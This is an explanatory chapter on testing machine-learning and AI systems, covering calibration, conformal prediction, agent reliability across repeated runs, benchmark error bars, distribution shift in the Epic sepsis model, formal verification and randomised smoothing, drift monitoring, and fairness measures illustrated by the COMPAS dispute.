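The lender could live more easily with a 12% failure rate if the model's scores showed which decisions were doubtful. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. The tester sorts cases into bins by score, finds the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of positive outcomes, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share positive in bin b − average score in bin b|

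where n_b is the number of cases in bin b and N is the total. Here is the calculation for the 1,000 test loans, with one bin on each side of the 0.70 threshold and invented average scores.

| Bin | Loans | Average score | Share repaid | Gap | Gap × share of loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and above | 760 | 0.90 | 720/760 = 0.947 | 0.047 | 0.036 |
| Below 0.70 | 240 | 0.45 | 80/240 = 0.333 | 0.117 | 0.028 |

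The expected calibration error is 0.036 + 0.028 = 0.064, or 6.4 percentage points. The model's scores are too low for the applicants it approves and too high for those it declines. The result depends on the choice of bins. With all applicants in a single bin, the average score would be 0.792 against a repayment rate of 0.800, and the error would shrink to 0.8 percentage points because the two gaps nearly cancel.

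A model with a low calibration error can still produce scores that are not useful. If 80% of borrowers repaid, a model that gave every applicant a score of 0.80 would have a calibration error of zero, but its scores would not distinguish borrowers who repaid from those who defaulted. Testers therefore also measure discrimination, the probability that a randomly chosen borrower who repaid has a higher score than a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted. A constant score does no better on this measure than scores assigned at random.

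### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The guarantee holds even if the model is poorly calibrated. In the split version, the lender sets aside n past loans that were not used in training. For each loan, it calculates a nonconformity score, which measures how badly the model's prediction fitted the true outcome. One simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to that outcome.

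The lender sorts these scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

as its cut-off, where α is the acceptable miss rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 loans and α = 0.10, the cut-off is the 900th score. Suppose it is 0.60. For a new applicant, the prediction set then includes every outcome with a nonconformity score of 0.60 or less, which means every outcome to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.40. An applicant with a repayment score of 0.85 gets the set {repays}. One with a score of 0.55 gets {repays, defaults}, and the lender might send that application to a loan officer.

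The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new applicant and the 999 earlier ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new applicant's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but the model's sets will more often contain both outcomes and so be less useful. It no longer holds under distribution shift, because the new applicants are then not exchangeable with the earlier ones.

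The 90% is an average over the loans that the lender might have set aside and over applicants. With 999 loans set aside, the true coverage for a particular cut-off will usually fall between 88% and 92%. Coverage can also differ between groups of applicants. If it is 92% for 900 people and 72% for another 100, then 828 + 72 = 900 of the 1,000 sets are correct, or 90%. The lender could set a separate cut-off for each group that it can identify and has enough loans for, but no method can guarantee 90% for every individual applicant without further assumptions.

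Users can also misread the guarantee when a set contains only one outcome. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants get sets containing both outcomes, and 100 of the 1,000 sets miss the true outcome. A set containing both outcomes cannot be wrong, so all 100 misses fall among the other 800 applicants, and 12.5% of the single-outcome predictions are wrong.

### Repeated runs of language models and agents

Unlike the invented loan model, a language model usually generates its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong answer on another. For an agent, which takes a series of actions with tools, an early difference can change the rest of the task. A single run per task is therefore weak evidence of whether the next run will succeed.

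Two measures summarise k attempts at the same task. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, which matters if a person can pick out the good answer. The second, pass^k, is the probability that all k succeed, which matters more to a company whose customers each get one attempt. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.9, pass@8 is almost 1, while pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43.

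An average success rate of 90% does not determine pass^8. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth has a pass^8 of 0.90, while an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a lower one. The first agent's owner can find the tasks it fails and give them to someone else. Only repeated runs of each task can distinguish the two agents.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on agents built from 15 models by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They used GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve web browsing and files, and τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated airline customers. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in word choice where they could, but results still varied, for example because of rounding differences in the computer's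 arithmetic and the load on the servers.

One measure of consistency is the average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeed. Five successes out of five score 1, while three out of five score 0.04. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because the measure is deliberately separate from ability.

Consistency was low across all the models. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, but an overall reliability score improved only a little. That score also covers robustness and the quality of the agents' confidence ratings. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways of solving a task. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, predate the GPT-6 series, so the pattern may have changed since.

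After each task, the agents also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The calibration of these ratings has improved in recent models, especially Claude models, but every agent was still badly overconfident on τ-bench. For most agents, setting aside the low-confidence τ-bench tasks raised accuracy no more than setting aside tasks at random, so a company could not have relied on most of these ratings to decide which cases an airline agent should pass to a person. On GAIA, most agents' ratings helped somewhat to separate successes from failures, though newer models' ratings were not clearly better at this.

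Rabanser and colleagues point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, in response to the objection that models will become reliable anyway as they improve. They accept that a model that is always right is also consistent and can safely be confident. They do not estimate a failure rate in the classical sense, for three reasons. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, so "failure" is ambiguous. It may meet websites, tools and requests that nobody listed in advance, so there is no settled operational profile. The software around it also keeps changing. A run of 3,000 tests without a failure would therefore support an upper limit on the failure rate for tasks like those tested, but not for the tasks users bring next year.

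### Error bars on benchmarks

Companies usually report the ability of language models as scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A score is an estimate from a sample of tasks, so the interval formula applies to it. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks. An agent that succeeded on 70% of 26 independent tasks would have a 95% margin of about 18 points either way, compared with about 7 points for GAIA's 165 tasks. Running each airline task five times gives 130 results, but this reduces only the uncertainty from variation between runs, because the sample still contains 26 tasks. Readers should also check what error bars represent, since those in this study show one standard error and a 95% interval is about twice as wide.

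Testers can compare two models more precisely by using the same tasks for both. Suppose model A answers 400 of 500 questions correctly and model B answers 415, a lead of three percentage points. If the tester treats the results as two separate samples, the margin of error on the difference is about 4.8 points, so the lead could be luck. But suppose only B is right on 30 questions, only A is right on 15, and both are right or both are wrong on the rest. These paired results give a margin of about 2.6 points, so B is probably better on questions of this kind.

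Scores also vary for reasons these formulas leave out. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the model version, the software around it and the run. A lead of one or two points on a company's launch page is therefore weak evidence that its model is better.

### Does a benchmark measure what its name suggests?

An estimate with a narrow error bar can still mislead if the benchmark measures the wrong thing. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in 24 of the original 50, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. The agents' accuracy rose significantly on the clean tasks, so some of the failures recorded on the full benchmark were due to errors in the benchmark itself. Their calibration also improved, because an agent that is confident and right looks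 overconfident when the answer key is wrong. An agent with web access can also score well by finding the answers online instead of working them out.

The name of a measure can mislead even when the answer key is correct. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate" for language models, based on factual questions on many topics. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not get right, including those it declines to answer. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates for November 2026 of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their maximum effort setting.

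Astra's 59% rate covers only the questions it did not answer correctly, so it is not the share of all its answers that are false. If a model with that rate got 600 out of 1,000 questions right, it would guess wrongly on 236 of the other 400 and decline 164, giving false answers to about 24% of all the questions. Astra came second to Claude Fable 5.2 on the same benchmark's measure of accuracy. The rate shows how a model behaves when it does not know the answer, which matters to users who cannot check its answers.

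A model that declined every question would have a guessing rate of zero, so a low rate does not show that a model knows much. The lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Comparing models therefore requires both accuracy and the guessing rate.

Two measures with the same name can also give very different results. According to Fortune, OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which the company later changed. That month Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for the same model, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Noise of a few points cannot explain the gap between the two Astra figures, so the tests must differ in their questions, their scoring or both. A bank using the model to answer customers' questions could not take either figure as its own failure rate. It would have to check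 the model's answers to a sample of its customers' real questions.

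## Testing a model under changed conditions and proving limits on its behaviour

A test result holds only for cases like those in the test. The invented lender's failure rate of 12% comes from loans it made in past years, and next year's applicants or economy may be different. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it is used on. How the lender can respond to a shift depends on which part of the data has changed.

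Suppose the lender starts advertising at universities. Many more applicants now have short employment histories, but an applicant with any given record is as likely to repay as before. Because only the inputs have shifted, the lender can reweight its old test results to match the new mix of applicants, provided its test data include enough recent graduates.

A recession might instead cut the share of applicants who would repay from 80% to 50%. If repayers still resemble earlier repayers, and defaulters still resemble earlier defaulters, then only the base rate has changed, and the lender can correct every score by dividing its odds by the same number. The average applicant's odds of repaying have fallen from 4 (80 to 20) to 1 (50 to 50), so that number is 4. A score of 0.70 means odds of 2.33 (70 to 30), which the correction reduces to 0.58, or a 37% chance of repaying. If the lender kept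 approving everyone above 0.70, the approved applicants with scores below 0.80 would be more likely to default than to repay. To keep a 70% chance of repayment at the threshold, the lender would have to raise the threshold to about 0.90.

A shift in the relation between input and outcome is harder to handle. Suppose interest rates on credit cards double. An applicant with the same income, debts and history as someone who repaid two years ago now faces much larger monthly bills and defaults. The application looks the same as before, so reweighting doesn't help. The lender needs recent loans with known outcomes to retrain the model.

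Real shifts often combine all three kinds, and a live trial can expose them. When Amsterdam piloted a welfare-fraud model, the gaps between groups differed from those found in testing. The lender can see a shift in the inputs as soon as applications arrive, but it can confirm the other two only when borrowers repay or default.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, an American company that sells software for hospital records, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 27,697 patients in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Epic had rated the model's ability to distinguish patients with sepsis from those without it at 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is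 no better than chance. The study measured 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Differences between hospitals explain only part of this gap. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used a definition closer to the US government's and excluded scores produced after clinicians had acted. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic's definition was different but its analysis wasn't wrong. Still, a model that predicts when doctors will order antibiotics can score well without giving them any new information.

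Later studies found similar results elsewhere. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled three studies of the original model and found discrimination of 0.65. In one of those studies, discrimination ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals, so a particular hospital could have learned little from even a correct average.

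Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital system can tune on data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Epic had reported discrimination of 0.83 to 0.86, and this time the measured discrimination was close to that or better. The new version also performed better than the original at every site.

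| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Discrimination | Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | Precision at that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases. Sepsis is more common at Michigan than at Emory, yet the model is only about half as precise there, so the base rate does not explain the differences in precision. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at spotting infections that patients bring with them than those that develop later in a hospital stay, which are more common at specialist centres like Michigan. Their figures leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood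 count was available, because Epic advises against using scores from that period. This excluded 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

The new version's measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the model silently on 198,494 visits in one Massachusetts hospital group and scored the same predictions against three official definitions. Discrimination was 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 under the three definitions. A hospital that compares a supplier's figure with its own should therefore first check that both use the same definition of sepsis.

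### Stress tests

The lender can't wait for every shift to happen, so its testers can change the inputs on purpose. They might corrupt an application by deleting the employment field or entering a monthly income as an annual one. They might write rare but possible applications, such as one from a 19-year-old with a large inheritance and no credit history. They might also look for the worst case, such as the smallest change that turns a refusal into an approval.

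A claim of robustness needs stated limits. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, give the example of an image classifier that must keep a stated minimum accuracy when testers add random noise of a stated severity. They stress that evidence about one type of change does not establish robustness to others. For example, the classifier might remain accurate under noise but fail on images taken in fog.

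A model could pass thousands of tests with random noise and still fail against an attacker whose changes are no larger. Suppose its score is the sum of 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by 1 or −1, and a tester raises or lowers each value by one unit at random. Most of the changes cancel out, so the score typically moves by about √10,000, or 100. An attacker who also changes each value by one unit, but chooses every direction to raise the score, moves it by 10,000.

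Resistance to attackers does not guarantee that a model will cope with natural changes either. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a model that recognises German traffic signs with 96.5% accuracy, but Chinese signs of the types used in both countries with only 81.5%. A second model is slightly less accurate on the German signs (95.3%) but more accurate on the Chinese ones (83.9%), so a buyer in China who relied on the German test would have picked the less accurate model for Chinese signs.

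A worst-case search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work. The designers of one set of problems in the 2026 competition hid counterexamples, which are inputs that violate the claimed property, where standard searches have trouble finding them. One tool found 45 of them, and another, which came third overall, found only 7.

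### Proving a property for every input in a range

Formal verification aims to prove that a model has a property for every input in a stated range, including untested inputs. One method passes the whole range through the network.

Suppose a neuron in the invented loan model takes an applicant's income and debts, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and computes

z = 2 × income − 3 × debts − 0.2

The neuron calculates z = 2 × income − 3 × debts − 0.2, then outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The lender wants to know the range of outputs for all applicants whose income is between 0.5 and 0.7 and whose debts are between 0.2 and 0.3. The lowest z comes from the lowest income and the highest debts, which give 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.3 − 0.2 = −0.1. The highest z comes from the highest income and the lowest debts, which give 2 × 0.7 − 3 × 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6. Because negative values become 0, the neuron's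 output lies between 0 and 0.6.

If the model's score is 0.68 + 0.2 × the neuron's output, the score lies between 0.68 and 0.80. The threshold is 0.70, so the lender cannot claim that the model approves every applicant in this range of incomes and debts. The applicant with the lowest income and highest debts scores 0.68, which is a counterexample. If the lender narrows the range of debts to between 0.20 and 0.22, the lowest z becomes 0.14 and the lowest score 0.708, which proves that the model approves every applicant in the smaller range.

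In a larger network, the verifier repeats this step for every neuron, layer by layer. The intervals tend to become too wide because the calculation doesn't account for neurons sharing inputs. Suppose two identical neurons each output between 0 and 0.6, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the calculated interval runs from −0.6 to 0.6. The method can therefore fail to certify a true claim, although anything it certifies is true. Stronger verifiers express each neuron's limits as formulas in the inputs, so that shared inputs can cancel out. They also split difficult problems into cases, such as one in which a neuron outputs 0 and one in which it doesn't. Each extra neuron split this way can double the number of cases.

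The 2026 competition ranked 13 verification tools. The test networks ranged from small artificial ones with about 100 parameters (the numbers that define a network) to an image classifier with 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track within the time limits, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

The properties are often narrow. One of the networks, trained to resist small changes, correctly labelled 83.5% of ordinary test photographs. α,β-CROWN certified that the label would stay correct for only 66.0% of them when each pixel value could change by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. For another 6.6%, it reached no answer within 1,000 seconds. A second network, trained for changes of up to 8 steps, had an ordinary accuracy of 57.2% and a certified accuracy of 35.5%.

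A verifier is software too, so it can have bugs. The competition organisers recorded 94 results from the fourth-placed tool, and one from the winner, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Many verifiers also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the computer that runs the network rounds numbers, which can change the answer in borderline cases. A longer-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is for tools to produce a proof when they find no counterexample, so that others do not have to trust the tool.

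For the invented lender, the most useful property to verify might be that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score if everything else stays the same. The competition includes similar problems, and a loan model with a few inputs is small enough to make such a proof realistic. But the proof would not show that the scores are accurate or that the software enters the right income.

### Randomised smoothing

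Cohen and colleagues took a different approach that works for networks of any size, because it doesn't look inside them. They build a new classifier around the original. To classify an image, it makes many copies, adds random noise to each, runs the original model on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the most likely class has probability pA under this noise and the runner-up has probability pB, then the new classifier's answer cannot change within a distance of

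R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose σ = 0.5, pA = 0.90 and pB = 0.10. Since Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.10) is −1.28, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. No attacker can change the answer by altering one pixel value by less than 0.64, or 1,000 pixel values by about 0.02 each. If the original model were less consistent, with pA = 0.60 and pB = 0.40, the radius would shrink to 0.13.

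The proof considers the worst model that fits these probabilities. With two classes, this model divides the images with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. If the attacker moves the image by a distance d, the probability of the original answer falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), where Φ reverses the conversion above. In the example, a move of 0.5 reduces it from 90% to 61%, and a move of 0.64 reduces it to 50%, where the answer could change. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no one can certify a larger radius from these two probabilities alone.

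Nobody knows pA exactly, so the tester estimates it from a sample and uses a lower limit. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, unlike a formal proof. If all of 10,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the calculation for a test without failures gives a lower limit for pA of 99.97% at 95% confidence. With two classes and σ = 0.5, that certifies a radius of about 1.7. Ten times as many copies would raise the radius only to about 2.0.

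In tests on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues found that more noise allows a larger radius but makes images harder to recognise.

| Radius | Noise (σ) | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy within the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

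The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original model, so a company that smooths its model for the test must also deploy the smoothed version. It also covers only changes within the radius, and fog or a different camera angle changes most pixels by far more than that.

### Why these proofs do not cover large language models

Size is one obstacle, because large language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters, far more than the largest network in the competition. Smoothing avoids that problem, but it needs a meaningful definition of a small change. Making a pixel slightly brighter rarely changes what a photograph shows, but adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction, and adding random noise to a sentence usually makes it unreadable as a sentence.

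The competition's benchmark for text classifiers shows how researchers work around this. A language model converts each sentence into numbers, and a small network of about 4,000 parameters uses 30 of them to sort the sentence into one of two classes. One version identifies users who ask whether they are talking to a machine. The verifier checks whether the class stays the same throughout the smallest box of numbers that contains a set of paraphrases of the sentence. The winning tool settled all 1,080 problems, proving the property in 418 and finding counterexamples in 662. But a counterexample may be a set of numbers that no real sentence produces, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover the language model.

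A bigger obstacle is defining good behaviour precisely enough to verify. A verifier needs a property such as "the score stays above 0.70", and there is no agreed way to translate "the answer is honest" or "the agent stays within its instructions" into limits on a network's outputs. Even if there were, a proof for prompts close to a given prompt would leave out almost everything users will type. The text benchmark paper suggests using verified classifiers as filters for larger systems. That could give a guarantee about the filter, but the model behind it would still need other evidence.

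### Evidence that expires

Aviation, rail and car companies have simplified assurance by considering only models that stop learning before they enter service. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) calls this restriction reasonable and pragmatic for certification. It keeps the model from changing, but the conditions the model operates in can still change, so the owner has to keep checking it.

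Drift monitoring compares recent data with the data from the original test. Lenders often use the population stability index, which sorts applicants into bands and adds up

(share now − share then) × ln(share now / share then)

over the bands. In the earlier test, 24% of applicants scored below 0.70 and 76% scored at or above it. Suppose the shares are now 36% and 64%. The index is 0.12 × 0.405 + (−0.12) × (−0.172) = 0.07. By a common rule of thumb, anything under 0.1 counts as stable, even though the lender now refuses half as many people again as before. More bands can only raise the index, so the choice of bands can decide whether anyone investigates.

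The index would also fail to detect a change in how applications relate to repayment. The lender needs repayment data to detect that, but its loans run for five years, so it would have to rely on early signs such as missed payments in the first three months. Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If each weekly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%.

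Dutta and colleagues calculated the sepsis model's performance each week and found no drift in almost six months. They had hidden the scores from clinicians, so the model could not influence treatment. Doctors who see alerts may order more blood cultures and antibiotics, and because those orders form part of the definition of sepsis, the alerts could make the model appear more accurate. Wong and colleagues had to consider this problem, so they compared sepsis rates before and after the launch and found no significant change.

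Some events should trigger a new test even if monitoring shows no problem. For the lender, these would include retraining the model, changing the supplier of credit files and starting to offer loans to the self-employed.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise some changes to medical AI in advance. A significant change to a medical device normally requires a new application. Under a predetermined change control plan, which Congress has allowed since 2022, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will make and test them, and their possible benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan. A plan for a tool that finds tumours on scans might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the new version misses no more tumours than the old one on a set of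 test scans.

This fixes the pass mark before anyone sees the result, although a pass means less if the manufacturer has tested many versions on the same scans. The plan covers only changes that the manufacturer makes to the tool. If a hospital starts to see older patients, the tool may perform worse without having been updated, and only monitoring would show this.

### What a robustness audit should require

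Owotogbe and colleagues tried to establish what a robustness audit should include. They screened 2,890 publications and derived 43 requirements from the 74 they kept. One is that the audit should state the claim, the system's boundary, the kinds of disturbance it covers and the reasons for leaving others out. Two others are monitoring with thresholds set in advance and reassessment whenever the data, users, attacks, model or conditions of use change.

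The researchers then invited 1,720 people with relevant experience to rate the requirements, and kept 128 valid responses. About 81% of the ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree", and 41 of the 43 requirements met the study's standard for strong support of at least 75% agreement and a median rating of at least 4 out of 5. Two respondents pointed out a gap concerning models, data and services from outside suppliers, so the researchers added a 44th requirement, which nobody has rated. Under this requirement, which would matter most for a lender that rents its model from another company, auditors must identify these dependencies and say how limited access to them restricts the conclusion.

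The survey is better evidence that the list is sensible than that it works. Only about 8% of those invited replied, and people who care about robustness audits were probably more likely to do so. Agreeing with a requirement is also easier than meeting it, which may take months of testing. Owotogbe and colleagues have not yet tried the requirements in a real audit. Users of the list must also choose the numbers themselves. An auditor could confirm that the lender had set a threshold for drift in advance, but would need other grounds to judge whether 0.1 was the right one.

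## Measuring fairness between groups

The invented lender based its claim about men and women only on their true positive rates, and other measures can lead to a different conclusion. The new results below are also invented and cover 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, assuming the lender knows who would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 800 | 600 |
| Approved | 800 | 600 |
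| Approved and would repay | 720 | 540 |
| Approved and would default | 80 | 60 |

In both groups, the model approves 90% of the people who would repay, and 90% of the people it approves would repay. But it approves 80% of applicants in group A and 60% in group B, which gives an impact ratio of 0.75 (60% divided by 80%). It also approves 40% of the people in group A who would default (80 out of 200), compared with 15% in group B (60 out of 400).

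### What each measure compares

| Measure | Moral idea behind it | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Both groups have an equal claim to loans | 80% | 60% |
| True positive rate | People who would repay deserve the same chance, whatever their group | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | The lender should be equally strict with people who would default | 40% | 15% |
| Precision | An approval should mean the same thing in both groups | 90% | 90% |
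| Calibration within groups | A score should mean the same thing in both groups | Depends on the scores | Depends on the scores |

*Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) reduces the dozens of proposed fairness measures to three families, which compare groups by selection rate, error rate, or the meaning of a score or decision.

Selection rates are the easiest to calculate because they require no repayment data, but they don't reflect who would repay. A model that approved every repayer and nobody else would still have an impact ratio of 0.75 here. The textbook's chapter *Classification* describes a company that hires at the same rate from two groups but chooses carefully in one and carelessly in the other. The carelessly chosen recruits do worse, which gives their whole group a bad record.

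The false positive rate is harder to interpret for loans than the true positive rate. The model treats A's defaulters worse if an unaffordable loan mainly harms the borrower, but B's defaulters worse if borrowers are better off with the money even when they don't repay it.

Calibration within groups is a weak test of fairness. Ordinary training often produces it, provided the model's inputs indicate which group a person belongs to. A lender can also discriminate while keeping its scores calibrated. Suppose it ignored everything except group membership and gave each person their group's repayment rate as a score, 0.80 in A and 0.60 in B. Both scores would be perfectly calibrated, but with a threshold of 0.70 the lender would refuse everyone in B, including the 600 people who would repay.

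### Treating like applicants alike

Another approach compares individuals instead of groups, and requires applicants who are alike in the ways that matter for a loan to get similar scores. Someone first has to decide which ways matter. A lender, for example, would need to decide whether a two-year employment gap counts equally against someone who was ill and someone who was raising a child. People who disagree about fairness will probably disagree about this too.

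A simpler test changes only a protected trait. The tester submits the same application twice, once from a man and once from a woman, and compares the scores. For a tool that reads CVs, the tester might change only the first name. A difference in scores is direct evidence of disparate treatment. But equal scores prove little, because a model that never receives the applicant's sex will always pass. Such a model may still give lower scores to part-time workers, most of whom may be women, and the test can't detect this because it leaves working hours unchanged.

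A more demanding version, counterfactual fairness, requires that the model would have made the same decision if the person had always been of the other sex, with whatever different job and income would have followed. Nobody can observe that alternative, so testing for it depends on a causal model of how sex affects work and income, and the lender would have to defend that model's assumptions.

### The COMPAS dispute

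The conflict between these measures became widely known through COMPAS, a tool made by Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Reporters at ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who was arrested again within two years. They counted every score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*), so a "positive" here is bad for the person, unlike in the loan example.

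| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the two middle rows that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe responded by citing the last row, which shows that a higher-risk rating meant about the same for both groups. Other critics of ProPublica showed that the scores were also calibrated by race. The two sides' figures could both be correct, because they measured different things.

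*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found, however, that an error in how the reporters selected people had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error also changes precision, but it has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates that ProPublica relied on.

### Why the measures conflict

The 40% and 15% in the loan example follow from the other figures. Let p be a group's base rate, TPR the true positive rate and PPV the precision. Out of N applicants, pN would repay, and the model approves TPR × pN of them. For every good approval there are (1 − PPV)/PPV bad ones. Dividing the bad approvals by the (1 − p)N people who would default gives the false positive rate:

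FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For A, this is 0.8/0.2 × 0.1/0.9 × 0.9 = 0.40. For B, it is 0.6/0.4 × 0.1/0.9 × 0.9 = 0.15. Only the first factor differs between the groups, and it depends solely on the base rate.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this formula to explain the COMPAS figures. If two groups have different base rates and a model has the same precision in both, its false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups. The useful exception is a model with no false positives at all, because its precision is 100% and its false positive rate zero in every group. (A model that approved only defaulters would be a useless exception, with a precision of zero in both groups.)

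Suppose COMPAS had a precision and a true positive rate of 60% for both races. With base rates of 51% and 39%, the formula gives false positive rates of 42% and 26%. Much of the gap that ProPublica found would therefore have appeared even if the tool's precision and true positive rate had been the same for both races.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. They considered three conditions:

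- Calibration within groups: among people in either group with a given score, that share turn out positive.
- Balance for the positive class: people who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who turn out negative have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three conditions only if the two groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

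The reason takes a few lines of algebra. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p. Let x be the average score of the people who would repay and y that of the people who would default. Then p = px + (1 − p)y, which rearranges to

p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x)

The left side is 4 for group A and 1.5 for group B. The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, so the right side can't equal both 4 and 1.5. Perfect prediction is an exception because x is then 1 and y is 0, so the right side is undefined. The result does not depend on where the scores come from, so it applies to a loan officer's estimates as much as to a model's.

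### Living with the conflict

Few people insist on exact equality, and allowing a small difference in one measure can greatly improve another. In the loan example, if the true positive rate stayed at 90% but precision were 92.5% in A and 87.5% in B, the gap in false positive rates would shrink from 25 points to about 10. The lender would still need a model that better distinguished A's repayers from its defaulters. Chouldechova also found that allowing slightly different precision for Black and white defendants made a wide range of error rates possible. Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which scores that nearly meet all three conditions require nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. Tolerances therefore help most when the groups are already similar.

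One way to choose between fairness measures is to start from the harm each kind of error causes. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives defendants rated high risk a longer sentence. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between the groups is the extra time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the extra time were 12 months, ProPublica's figures would mean that Black defendants who would not reoffend got sentences about 2.6 months longer on average than their white counterparts. That is a strong reason to care about false positives in sentencing. If a high-risk rating led to an offer of drug treatment instead, missing people who needed it might be the more serious error.

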